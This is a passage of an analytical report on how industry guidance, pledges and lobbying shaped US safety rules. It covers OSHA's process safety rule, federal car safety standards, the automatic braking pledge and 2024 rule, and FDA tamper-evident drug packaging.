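The contractor provisions had more mixed origins. A contractor had been working near the release at the Phillips plant, and OSHA commissioned the John Gray Institute at Lamar University to study contract labour in the petrochemical industry. Reviewers working for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, attacked the study's methods, and OSHA said it had not based the rule on the study. Many plant owners objected that the proposal might make them responsible for training other firms' workers. But ORC and a trade association of contractors both asked for stronger provisions with clearer responsibilities, so OSHA was not simply overruling the industry.

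The final rule leaves training to the contractor. The plant owner must check a contractor's safety record before hiring it, but may still hire one with a poor record. The owner must also explain the hazards to the contractor, review its performance periodically and keep a log of injuries to the contractor's workers in process areas.

### The tests since 1992

*RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that in 1996 the EPA based one tier of its own accident-prevention rule, the Risk Management Program, on OSHA's 1992 rule. The EPA's rule also protects the public and the environment outside the plant.

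In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, criticised OSHA for making too few thorough inspections. It also urged the agency to extend the rule's management-of-change requirement to corporate decisions such as mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. The 1992 text covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but does not mention organisational changes. Neither criticism disputed the rule's basic design.

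OSHA has not completed a revision of the 1992 rule. President Obama ordered a review in August 2013, and the agency then asked for information, convened a small-business panel in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* page. Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived* reports that work stalled when President Trump first took office. By spring 2025 the project had moved to "long-term actions", a category for work not expected soon, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* shows it was still in that category in the 2026 agenda.

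The EPA's rule has changed with each recent administration. The Office of Management and Budget's 2026 entry on the rule lists new requirements in 2017, the repeal of several major ones in 2019 and a further set in 2024. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind or modify most of the accident-prevention changes made in 2024, including those on safer technologies. One stated aim is to realign the programme with OSHA's rule. The agency expects the proposal to save companies roughly $235 million to $240 million a year. The 2026 agenda still listed it as a proposal, and Beveridge & Diamond report that the EPA expected to finish it in late 2026.

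The practices that ORC and API wrote down have therefore stayed in binding law through a disaster, several attempts at revision and changes of government. This is a much stronger case of lasting influence than Responsible Care, because OSHA itself recorded that it had borrowed from them. The rule's survival is weaker evidence of its quality, because it lasted through revisions that OSHA started and did not finish, rather than through a review that ended in a decision to keep it.

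### A workable rule or a weak one?

Supporters can point to the variety of workplaces involved. Corbett reports that the proposal covered 27,775 establishments in 95 industry subgroups, from refineries to food manufacturers. OSHA could hardly have written equipment specifications for all of them, and the industry guidance gave it requirements that some companies had already begun to use.

The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union thought those requirements too easy. Its representative told OSHA that the proposal's message to industry was essentially "Do what you have done". But the guidance described what leading companies thought everyone should do, which was well beyond what most plants were doing. OSHA's consultants found no industry in full compliance, and Ozog and Stickles, whose firm advised refineries, wrote that regular hazard reviews of existing plants were rare. BP estimated that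 its Marcus Hook refinery would need more than 50,000 hours of work to start a programme based on API's guide.

The union had a better case on outside checks. Under the rule, a company analyses its own hazards, decides how to deal with its own team's recommendations and audits itself. It does not have to notify OSHA that it runs a covered plant, because the agency planned to get locations from the EPA. Only a thorough inspection can show whether a well-documented safety programme is sound, which is why the shortage of inspections before Texas City mattered so much.

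OSHA predicted that after five years the rule would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic accidents by at least 80 percent. ORC agreed, but the forecast was based largely on companies' accounts of their own programmes, and the budget office cited one programme that had cut accidents by only 56 percent. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reported that releases which injured or killed people had increased by nearly 50 percent in recent years. However, a national count cannot show how many accidents would have happened without the rule.

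Without the industry's guidance, OSHA would probably still have regulated how companies manage safety, since its inspectors had recommended that before ORC's report appeared, and New Jersey, Delaware and California had already passed accident-prevention laws. The wording and some of the exceptions would have differed. The unions' main demands included at least 40 hours of initial training for workers whose jobs could affect a dangerous process, and 80 for the managers in charge. Companies would have fought those demands in any case, so the early guidance does not fully explain why the rule left them out.

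## US car safety standards that wrote existing practice into law

Ford began advertising the safety of its 1956 models in September 1955, eleven years before any federal agency could set general safety standards for new cars. The company dropped the theme within months. The first federal standards covered much of the equipment that Ford had promoted, but the officials who wrote them worked from other documents.

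### Ford's campaign and General Motors' opposition

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979) traces the campaign to crash research at Cornell University, which found that people thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to be seriously hurt as those who stayed inside. Ford ran its own crash tests and helped pay for Cornell's. Its 1956 cars all had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under a driver's weight, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Seat belts and padding cost extra. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, argued inside the company that the government would soon intervene if carmakers did not act. He also needed a selling point, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own.

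General Motors (GM) thought that talk of crashes would put people off driving. GM dominated the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and its safety engineer chaired the association's committee on seat belts. In 1955 the committee concluded that belts were not essential and that recommending them would be unethical until more was known. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it. The association also helped stop the American Standards Association's plan to write a belt standard. The engineers' own society issued recommendations that November, but buyers had little protection. Early in 1956 Consumers Union tested 39 belt brands, and 26 failed.

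Ford's managers ordered the change of theme in January 1956, and by March the company was again advertising styling and power. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 percent that year, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Between 11 and 14 percent of Ford buyers ordered seat belts, more than the suppliers could deliver. These figures hardly support the industry's conclusion that safety doesn't sell. Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop. That would explain the timing better than the sales do, but Nader was one of GM's fiercest critics.

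Ford's lead did not produce a rule at the time, because there was no agency to write one and, with the market leader opposed, no common industry practice to base it on. It did not prevent later regulation either. Ronan suggests that Ford's retreat may even have helped bring regulation about by showing that competition would not make cars safer. This is conjecture, but it fits the finding that a few holdouts can spoil a voluntary effort.

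### The 1966 act and the first standards

Congress held hearings on car safety in 1956. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) describes the hearings' most important result as a law requiring certain safety devices on cars that the federal government bought. The General Services Administration, which does the government's purchasing, wrote the specifications in 1964. They applied only to the government's cars, but they gave regulators a text to start from.

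By 1966 Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and his dispute with GM had made car safety a national issue. During the Senate hearings that year, Time reported, a Ford vice-president proposed that carmakers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. This late attempt to forestall regulation failed. Rothberg (1976) reports in *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* that the Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to none.

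The act told a new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to set practicable and objective performance standards for all new vehicles. Congress wanted the first standards by 31 January 1967 and said they must be based on existing ones. The Senate did not hold its hearing on William Haddon, the agency's first head, until 13 October 1966. His staff published proposals in early December and final standards in early February. Of the 22 original standards for passenger cars that Bunch and Kubacki list, 16 came wholly or partly from the government's purchasing specifications. Two more came from the Society of Automotive Engineers alone, and the standard on fitting seat belts came from manufacturers' existing practice. Manufacturers had also sent in a list of standards they could meet with existing technology and factories. In *Testimony of Robert Brenner* (1969), the agency's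 acting director told Congress that even the next year's additions were mostly simple features.

The standards covered door latches, steering columns, belts and interior padding, all of which Ford had promoted in 1956. Ford may have had some influence by showing that such features could be built and sold. But the documented source of the standards is the purchasing specifications, and both Ford and the government could draw on Cornell's research.

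GM has a better claim to have shaped the standard for steering columns, despite its record on belts. Cornell's work had identified the column as one of the most promising places to prevent deaths, and the makers, chiefly GM's Saginaw division, then spent more than eight years developing columns that absorb energy. All GM cars and some Chryslers had them before the standard. The standard rewrote the purchasing specification, requiring that the force on a dummy torso's chest not exceed 2,500 pounds when it hits the wheel at 15 miles per hour. The agency proposed stricter versions in 1967 and 1970 but dropped both after the makers objected. By 1978 the only amendment it had adopted was one GM had requested, which exempted some cars so that their steering wheels could hold airbags. GM's practice was therefore written into the rule and remained there after the first attempts to revise it. But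 the agency might have required something similar without GM, since Cornell had already identified the steering column as a priority.

### Ford's reply to the proposals

In its comments of January 1967, which Bunch and Kubacki reprint, Ford supported the act's purpose but attacked many of the details. Its main complaint was that it had too little time. Its 1968 cars could not meet the proposed strength for seat anchorages, and many of its 1969 models were already too far along to change. One proposal would have made mirrors stick out about eight inches from the side of most Fords. Another would have let the steering wheel move back no more than three inches in a crash, though Ford's experiments suggested that five might be safer.

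Ford also argued that the law barred the agency from going well beyond current practice in its first standards, because Congress had said that those standards must rest on existing ones.

Henry Ford II was blunter. According to Press' *Safety Standards May Close Plants* (1966), he told reporters in December that the proposals could make some cars impossible to build. The Cry Wolf Project's *Quote* page, from a campaign that collects failed industry warnings, quotes him as saying "we'll have to close down" if the company could not meet the standards. A retired trade-association official who had followed the standards from the start later took a much milder view, rating all but one of the original 22 as acceptable or better. He thought the exception, on wheel nuts and hub caps, was a whim. He gave this rating about ten years afterwards, and it covered the final standards, which sometimes differed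 from the proposals Ford had attacked. For example, the makers challenged the first version of the padding standard in court, then worked out a replacement with the agency.

### From forcing technology to following it

The agency next tried to make carmakers develop technology they were not planning to sell. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes how that failed. In its first decade, the agency lost six of the ten court challenges to its rules. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a technology worked, but carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply, so no such evidence existed for new technology.

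Truck brakes show how this worked. In the early 1970s the agency set stopping distances that in practice required antilock brakes. In 1978 a court told it to produce better data on how reliable those brakes were in use before enforcing the requirement. American truck makers then stopped developing them, and one supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. Evidence of reliability eventually came from abroad, where about 1.5 million sets were in use in Europe and 900,000 in Australia by 1991. The agency adopted a new antilock rule in 1995, and in 2009 it required most tractor-trailers to stop within roughly the distance it had first proposed almost forty years earlier.

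Judges treated recalls much more favorably than rules. The agency needed to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a handful of vehicles, not that anyone had been hurt. It therefore shifted its effort from rules to recalls, although a later federal survey attributed only 2.4 percent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle. Mashaw and Harfst attribute the shift only partly to the courts. They also cite the Reagan administration, which wanted fewer rules, and a powerful House committee chairman, who blocked attempts to revive them.

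Rulemaking picked up again after 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it. From late 2002 to 2013 the agency issued eight major safety rules. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that all of them largely required what makers were already fitting, had promised to fit, or could easily supply. In December 2003, for example, the carmakers' association pledged better head protection for drivers in side crashes, in half of its members' vehicles by September 2007 and all of them by 2009. The agency proposed a rule five months later. The final version, in 2007, went further than the pledge by also covering the front passenger and measuring injuries to the chest and abdomen, but makers could meet it with the same kinds of airbag.

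Delay can turn a demanding rule into one that writes existing practice into law. When Congress began seriously debating backup cameras in 2005, buyers could get one built in on 5 percent of cars. The agency missed its 2011 deadline for the rule and issued it in 2014, when the figure was 85 percent.

Mashaw and Harfst acknowledge that Cary Coglianese disputed the story of retreat, telling a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. They answer that a count of rules cannot show how much any of them changed. That is fair, but it means their case depends on a close reading of individual rules. Their main example is stability control.

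### Stability control

Electronic stability control uses a computer to brake individual wheels when a driver is about to lose control. It first appeared on passenger cars in 1998. Congress ordered a standard in 2005. The agency proposed one in September 2006 and finished it in April 2007, which is very fast for a federal rule.

Carmakers had fitted the system to 29 percent of light vehicles of the 2006 model year and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. The rule required 55 percent in 2009, 75 percent in 2010, 95 percent in 2011 and, with a few exceptions, every vehicle after that. The agency took its definition of the system from a Society of Automotive Engineers document and based its driving test on systems already on sale, 98 percent of which passed. The average cost was $58 a vehicle.

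The agency estimated that stability control in every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of these, assuming that without it makers would never have gone beyond 71 percent. Mashaw and Harfst find this implausible. Ford had already announced that it would fit the system to all its vehicles, and a maker that left out a cheap device its competitors supplied would have risked losing customers and being held liable in court. Mashaw and Harfst extend the earlier trend and estimate that the industry would have reached 100 percent without the rule between 2012 and 2015.

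If they are right, the rule brought a one-time gain rather than a yearly one. The table compares the rule's requirements with a straight line through the carmakers' figures for 2006 and 2011.

| Model year | Rule requires | Trend without the rule | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 2010 | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 24 |
| 2012 | 100% | 79% | 21 |
| 2013 | 100% | 88% | 12 |
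| 2014 | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The differences add up to 74 points, so the rule put stability control into additional vehicles equal to about three-quarters of one year's sales. If makers would have finished the rollout by 2012 anyway, the total is 37 points. One year's new vehicles save roughly as many lives over their whole time on the road as a fully equipped fleet saves in a year. Based on the agency's estimates of how well the system works, the rule would have saved between 2,000 and 7,000 lives in total. That is far fewer than the agency claimed over the long run, but it is a lot for a rule that cost so little. "Illusory", Mashaw and Harfst's word for rules of this kind, therefore seems too harsh.

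The trend is uncertain and could be too low or too high. The agency first proposed a slower start, with 30 percent in 2009, and sped it up after seeing six manufacturers' production plans. Those plans are secret, but they may have been above the straight-line trend, in which case the rule had less effect. On the other hand, manufacturers drew up their plans for 2011 after Congress had ordered a standard, so some of the 71 percent may be anticipatory compliance, and fewer cars might have been equipped if no rule had been expected.

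### Airbags

The agency tried to lead the industry on airbags. Its early rule on "passive restraints" called for airbags or automatic belts, which protect people without the driver doing anything. In 1972 a court struck down most of the rule because the crash-test method was not objective enough. The decision left one option, a device that stopped the car from starting until people had buckled up. Makers installed it in 1974 models, and the public hated it. Safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned any requirement for it in 1974.

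The agency later issued another version of the rule that let carmakers choose the technology. They chose automatic belts that people could unbuckle and leave unfastened. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule, arguing that such belts might achieve nothing. In 1983 the Supreme Court held the cancellation unlawful, partly because the agency had not explained why it could not simply require airbags.

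Airbags were ready for mass production years before a mandate put them into large numbers of cars. Mashaw and Harfst say that hardly any were sold without a mandate, and that thousands of people died because of the delay. They also think the airbag industry might have died out if the agency had not kept threatening to require airbags. The agency estimates that airbags had saved nearly 43,000 people by 2012. Regulators who waited for carmakers to adopt airbags first would have waited a very long time, because buyers did not yet want them and each carmaker could see that.

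Rules that write existing practice into law can also save lives, once every car has the feature and other laws can build on it. The agency credits seat belts with saving about 330,000 lives over the same period, though the original standard for fitting them only required what carmakers were already doing. Much of that benefit depended on later state laws that made people wear them.

### Whose influence, and over what?

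Apart from GM's steering column, these rules show little sign of any individual maker's influence. Regulators took the wording of the stability control standard from an engineering society and based its test on cars from many companies. The side-crash pledge came from a trade association. Even Ford's early promise to fit stability control throughout its range gave it little advantage, because nearly all its competitors' systems also passed the test, and a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs would want a rule that some of them fail.

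The industry as a whole had a good deal of influence on the stability control rule, which would almost certainly have been different if carmakers had not already been selling the technology. Congress would probably not have ordered a standard for something nobody sold, and after its defeats in the 1970s the agency would have had trouble defending one. So the makers largely determined the content of the rule, though they gained little beyond avoiding a redesign and a lawsuit. The rule then changed their conduct only modestly. How much it achieved is a separate question, which depends partly on whether stability control would have spread without it.

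The larger benefit to carmakers may be influence over which features the agency regulates. If the agency requires only what is already common, it will never require features that customers dislike, because those don't become common. Devices that block a driver's phone while the car is moving have existed for years, and few people want one. Mashaw and Harfst note that in 2013 the agency dealt with distracting built-in screens through voluntary guidelines, even though it could have written a binding standard. They want the agency to act before half of new cars have a feature, which would give carmakers less control over the timing. The truck-brake case suggests that the agency would still need proof, which could come from use on another country's roads.

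## The automatic braking pledge of 2016 and the stricter rule that followed

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has not reacted or is braking too gently. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepted a promise from carmakers to install AEB, instead of writing a rule. Eight years later the agency issued a rule that at most one of the cars it had tested could meet.

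### What the carmakers promised

In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, challenged carmakers to make AEB standard. Ten makers agreed that month, and meetings followed to settle the terms. On 17 March 2016 IIHS (2016) announced that 20 makers, with more than 99 percent of the US market, had joined. They pledged to fit AEB to virtually all cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds by 1 September 2022. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, was three years later.

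"Virtually all" meant 95 percent, and the performance test was an easy one that IIHS already used. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approached the target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph passed. Cars also needed a collision warning that met some of NHTSA's existing timing requirements. Automakers vouched for their own systems and reported their progress every year. The terms in NHTSA's fact sheet include no penalty for failing to meet the commitment.

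The automakers kept the pledge. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that 15 of them reached 95 percent early and the other five reached it in the production year that ended in August 2023. In that last year, General Motors went from 73 to 98 percent and Porsche from 70 to 96. Because the target for heavier vehicles applied to a maker's whole output, a company could meet it while leaving most of its big trucks without AEB. General Motors had already met it with AEB on 6 percent of its vehicles above 8,500 pounds. Stellantis was the last company to meet it, in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

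### The petition that NHTSA refused

In January 2016, two months before the announcement, the consumer groups Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require AEB on all light vehicles. They argued that nobody could enforce a voluntary commitment and that this one set easier tests than NHTSA's own safety ratings. The commitment also left out a feature they wanted, which adds force when a driver brakes too weakly.

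The law gave NHTSA 120 days to answer the petition. NHTSA missed the deadline, and in November the petitioners sued. In *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016), Public Citizen complained that officials and carmakers had negotiated the pledge "behind closed doors". That is only partly fair, because NHTSA put minutes of the meetings in a public file. Consumer groups did not take part in those meetings, though, and had a separate one in late January.

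NHTSA refused the petition on 18 January 2017, two days before a new president took office. In its notice in the Federal Register (2017), the agency cited the pledge as a main reason. It expected the pledge and safety ratings together to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It also expected a rule to take up to three years longer, saw no evidence of a market failure, and had other rules it considered more urgent. It added that it could start a rulemaking later if necessary.

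The record is seldom this clear when companies succeed in forestalling a rule. The pledge also demanded little and included nearly the whole industry, which is the kind of programme Malhotra and colleagues found politically effective. However, NHTSA had asked for the pledge, so it may have decided against a rule before the carmakers promised anything.

### The rule of May 2024

In the infrastructure act of November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for AEB and require it on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023 and published the final version, available on govinfo, on 9 May 2024.

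| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding federal standard |
| Share of new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 95%, in stages by weight | All |
| Test with a vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Speeds at which the brakes must respond to a vehicle ahead | None set beyond the tests | About 6 to 90 mph |
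| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact in tests, in daylight and darkness; brakes must respond at about 6 to 45 mph |
| Braking when there is no danger | No requirement | Two tests |
| Deadline | September 2022, or September 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, or a year later for small makers |

The rule also requires a car to warn its driver when AEB is not working properly, and bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except for law enforcement.

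Hardly any of the rule comes from the pledge. NHTSA based its tests on those in its own ratings programme and raised the speeds. It relied largely on international standards for the dummy cars and pedestrians. Even IIHS, which had helped broker the pledge, petitioned for a requirement that pedestrian detection work in the dark.

### Why the pledge did not set the rule's terms

Congress required a rule, but its act does not explain why the rule was so strict. The act did not specify stopping distances or test speeds, and NHTSA used its older powers under the 1966 safety act to require braking for pedestrians.

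The agency went further mainly because of the evidence on crashes. The vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph, the top speed in the pledge's tests. The pledge also did not require cars to detect pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths had risen from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019, and 77 percent of them happen in the dark.

The pledge had also made a strict rule cheaper. About 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of AEB, so most already carried the necessary sensors. NHTSA estimated that 95 percent of vehicles would need only better software to comply and that the rest would need an extra radar. It put the total cost at $354 million a year and expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries annually. Early action had encouraged a stricter rule, as in the ratchet effect Puller describes.

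The carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, cited the pledge in arguing against the rule. It said NHTSA's 2023 tests could not show the standard was practicable, because makers had designed the tested cars only to meet the pledge. NHTSA (2024) answered that one of the cars had met the new requirements anyway and cost less than the average new car. The Alliance pointed out that even this car had not avoided contact on every run of the hardest test.

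The trend was better evidence for NHTSA. In an IIHS test at 43.5 mph, the share of vehicles that stopped in time on every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models. The agency accepted that its rule would force carmakers to improve their technology, and maintained that the law allowed this. Given how courts had treated such rules in the 1970s, the industry had some reason to contest that point.

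### Petitions, a lawsuit and a proposed delay

In June 2024 the Alliance and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider. Among other things, they wanted the rule to permit contact at up to about 6 mph, let a car fail some of its test runs, and let drivers switch the system off. In November the agency refused all three requests. It made only small changes, such as clarifying the requirements for warning signals and correcting a pedestrian test that was too hard for very narrow cars.

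The president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026). The Alliance filed its *Petition for Review* (2025) with the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Three days later the Trump administration took office and told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The U.S. Department of Transportation then delayed the November changes. In February it asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the Alliance did not object. Harris and colleagues report that the case was still on hold in April 2026 and that the 2029 deadline had not changed.

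On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, or September 2032 for small makers. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that they could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also worried about cars that brake unexpectedly, and wants to give makers time to produce systems that drivers will trust. The public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA also asked whether core parts of the rule are practicable, so it may later propose weakening the requirements as well as postponing them.

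Safety groups objected the same day. The National Consumers League (2026) condemned the delay. Chase (2026), who heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes insurers, called it unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*. She noted that the original rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

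The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that makers can meet the rule, because a system can count towards it and still hit a car at 15 mph. Chase's argument about timing is better, since nearly three years remained before the deadline and the IIHS results had improved greatly in a single model year. But the IIHS test ran well below 62 mph, so it doesn't contradict what NHTSA reports about high speeds.

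If all new vehicles built during a two-year delay lacked the required systems, about 720 more people would die over those vehicles' lifetimes, based on NHTSA's 2024 estimate. The number would be lower if many makers complied early, as the agency expected then, or if the systems worked less well than it assumed.

### Did the pledge save lives sooner?

The pledge probably prevented some injuries, though nobody has measured how many. In 2016 IIHS predicted that it would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. By 2023 the institute had raised this to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, based on its finding that AEB combined with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by half. These are projections, and the announcements don't estimate how many cars would have had AEB without the pledge. Safety ratings also encouraged carmakers to install AEB, and IIHS, as one of the pledge's sponsors,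 had an interest in its success.

The best sign that the pledge itself made a difference is that General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each raised their share of vehicles with automatic braking by about 25 percentage points in the year of the deadline. NHTSA also observed that stability control and rear-view cameras had reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while its ratings programme was promoting them.

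The effect on deaths is harder to judge. The IIHS projections do not include deaths, and the pledge's tests covered only low speeds, at which few people die. Some carmakers fitted systems that performed much better than the pledge required, but they may have done so to earn good safety ratings.

### Did it delay the rule?

The 2017 refusal shows that the pledge helped keep a rule off NHTSA's agenda, though the length of the resulting delay is less certain. In 2016 the agency thought a requirement could take effect in 2025 at the earliest. The actual rule takes effect in 2029, which suggests a delay of about four years.

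Heavy trucks are a useful comparison because the pledge did not cover them. NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to begin work on an AEB rule for trucks but did not propose one until June 2023, the same month it proposed one for cars. Without the pledge, a rule for cars might have moved just as slowly. Trucks differ from cars in many ways, and this is a single case, but it makes four years look more like an upper limit than a likely figure.

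An earlier rule would probably also have been weaker. The 2016 petitioners asked for the tests NHTSA had adopted, planned or developed by then, and the 2023 proposal went beyond the existing tests. Drivers may therefore have got basic AEB a few years sooner, but a moderate legal standard later or not at all, before a much stricter one. Whether that was a good trade depends largely on when the strict rule takes effect.

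### Where the industry's later influence came from

The pledge helped carmakers avoid a mandate for more than five years, but it does not meet the test of lasting influence, because the agency did not copy its terms and mentioned it in the rule mainly to explain why the pledge was not enough.

Carmakers got more from ordinary rulemaking. NHTSA had proposed giving them three years to comply with most of the rule and four for the hardest pedestrian tests. After reading the comments, it allowed five years for all the requirements and limited the speeds at which the brakes must work.

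The proposed delay is mostly due to the change of administration. NHTSA had rejected the industry's main objections in November 2024, and the court has not forced it to reconsider them. The lawsuit gave the new administration a convenient reason to review the rule, but officials could have proposed a later deadline without it. The 2025 test results may also have had some influence, since a different administration might have hesitated to enforce a standard that current cars often failed.

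The pledge may have made the delay easier to defend. Morrison began his statement by saying that AEB is already standard on almost all light vehicles and prevents countless crashes, which makes waiting until 2031 sound less dangerous.

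## Drug safety standards written with and without the industry

Carmakers took part only as outsiders in drafting the braking rule that replaced their pledge. Drug makers have often been much more involved in drafting. In 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked their trade association for a packaging standard and issued a rule based on it within weeks. Since 1990 the industry's associations have worked with regulators in the body that writes international guidelines on drug testing. Companies had less control over the public registration of trials, which prosecutors and journal editors pressured them to adopt, and even less over the evidence the FDA requires before anyone may sell a new drug.

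### Packaging after the Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. The capsules were made at two factories in different months, yet all the deaths occurred in one area within days. Investigators concluded that someone had poisoned the capsules after they left the factories and then put the bottles on shop shelves. The packaging met every FDA requirement of the time, but neither the snap-top bottle nor its cardboard box had a seal a buyer could check.

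A file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983), which was considering its own tampering law, contains the federal rule and the FDA commissioner's testimony to Congress. Within days of the deaths, the commissioner asked the Proprietary Association, the trade body for makers of non-prescription drugs, to set up a task force on packaging. The association's technical committee first met on 7 October, and its board endorsed the committee's conclusions on 14 October. FDA published a final rule on 5 November, 36 days after it learned of the first deaths.

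The association recommended a performance standard under which each package would have an indicator or barrier to show the buyer if anyone had opened it, and a label describing that feature. The FDA adopted both ideas, the first in nearly the same words, and let manufacturers choose the technology. It listed 11 acceptable types, including film wrappers, blister packs and seals under the cap.

FDA added some requirements of its own. The barrier had to have a distinctive design, so that a poisoner could not replace it with plain tape. The rule covered mouthwashes and a few other cosmetics as well as drugs. Capsules and other vulnerable products had to comply by February 1983, tablets by May, and everything on shop shelves by February 1984. FDA based these dates partly on what the association had told it about the supply of packaging machines.

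The companies wanted a federal rule. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had approved its own packaging ordinance on 4 October, and other places were considering theirs. The FDA's rule preempted any state or local packaging requirement that was not identical to it. Two days before the rule came out, Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982) told the health secretary that Tylenol's maker was developing tamper-resistant packaging for its whole product line and that a uniform federal rule was necessary to restore consumer confidence. Preventing a federal rule would have gained the company little, since its own promise might not have reassured frightened customers.

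FDA expected most manufacturers to change their packaging even without a rule. If so, the rule mainly sped up the change, made the remaining manufacturers comply and kept the standard uniform. FDA estimated the cost at one or two cents a package, and the association estimated two to ten cents. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983) surveyed drug companies and packaging suppliers by post and found that the drug companies' costs had risen much less than their prices.

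To move so fast, FDA skipped the usual proposal and comment period. It argued that delay would endanger the public, and it cited its discussions with industry as a reason to think the rule was workable. Everyone else could comment only once the rule was final. Hamm also points out that this rule didn't specify how well a package must work, whereas the rule on child-resistant packaging required closures to pass set tests.

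### Later deaths and revisions

FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) records that three more people died in 1986, again from contaminated capsules, and that in 1989 FDA required two tamper-resistant features on packages of hard capsules unless the manufacturer sealed each capsule. It also describes the deaths of two people in Washington State in February 1991 from cyanide in counterfeit Sudafed capsules. The packaging had worked as the rule intended, but the victims took the capsules despite visible signs of tampering. Someone had cut the foil, the lot numbers did not match, and the capsules were too large and lacked the company's logo.

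Pink Sheet's *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort* reports that the trade association fought attempts to legislate against capsules. When FDA considered a ban after the 1991 deaths, the association, by then renamed, argued that many people find capsules easiest to swallow and that some medicines cannot be made in another form. FDA tentatively agreed and added that a ban might make people careless about other products.

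In 1994 FDA instead proposed requiring makers to seal every hard capsule and replacing the term "tamper-resistant" in the rule with "tamper-evident". It also asked whether to set a performance standard based on how likely a buyer was to notice tampering, which would have filled the gap Hamm had seen eleven years earlier. The association replied that such standards were unnecessary because a policy guide already existed, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA Establishment of TRP Performance Standards*. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) made sealing compulsory and adopted the new term, but set no such performance standard.

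Packaging World's *Drug makers worry over new FDA rules* reports that the major manufacturers supported sealing, while small ones feared the cost. The large firms may have hoped to raise their rivals' costs, but they also had the most to lose from another poisoning.

The packaging rule is a good example of lasting industry influence. FDA wrote in 1994 that it had based its first approach on recommendations developed with industry experts, and the core of the 1982 definition survived the revisions that followed the later deaths. The influence came from the trade association rather than any one company. This was only partly anticipatory compliance, because FDA had asked for the recommendations and had already begun to plan a rule. Without the association, FDA would still have required some kind of seal, though a ban on capsules might have been more likely.

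### How an international guideline is written

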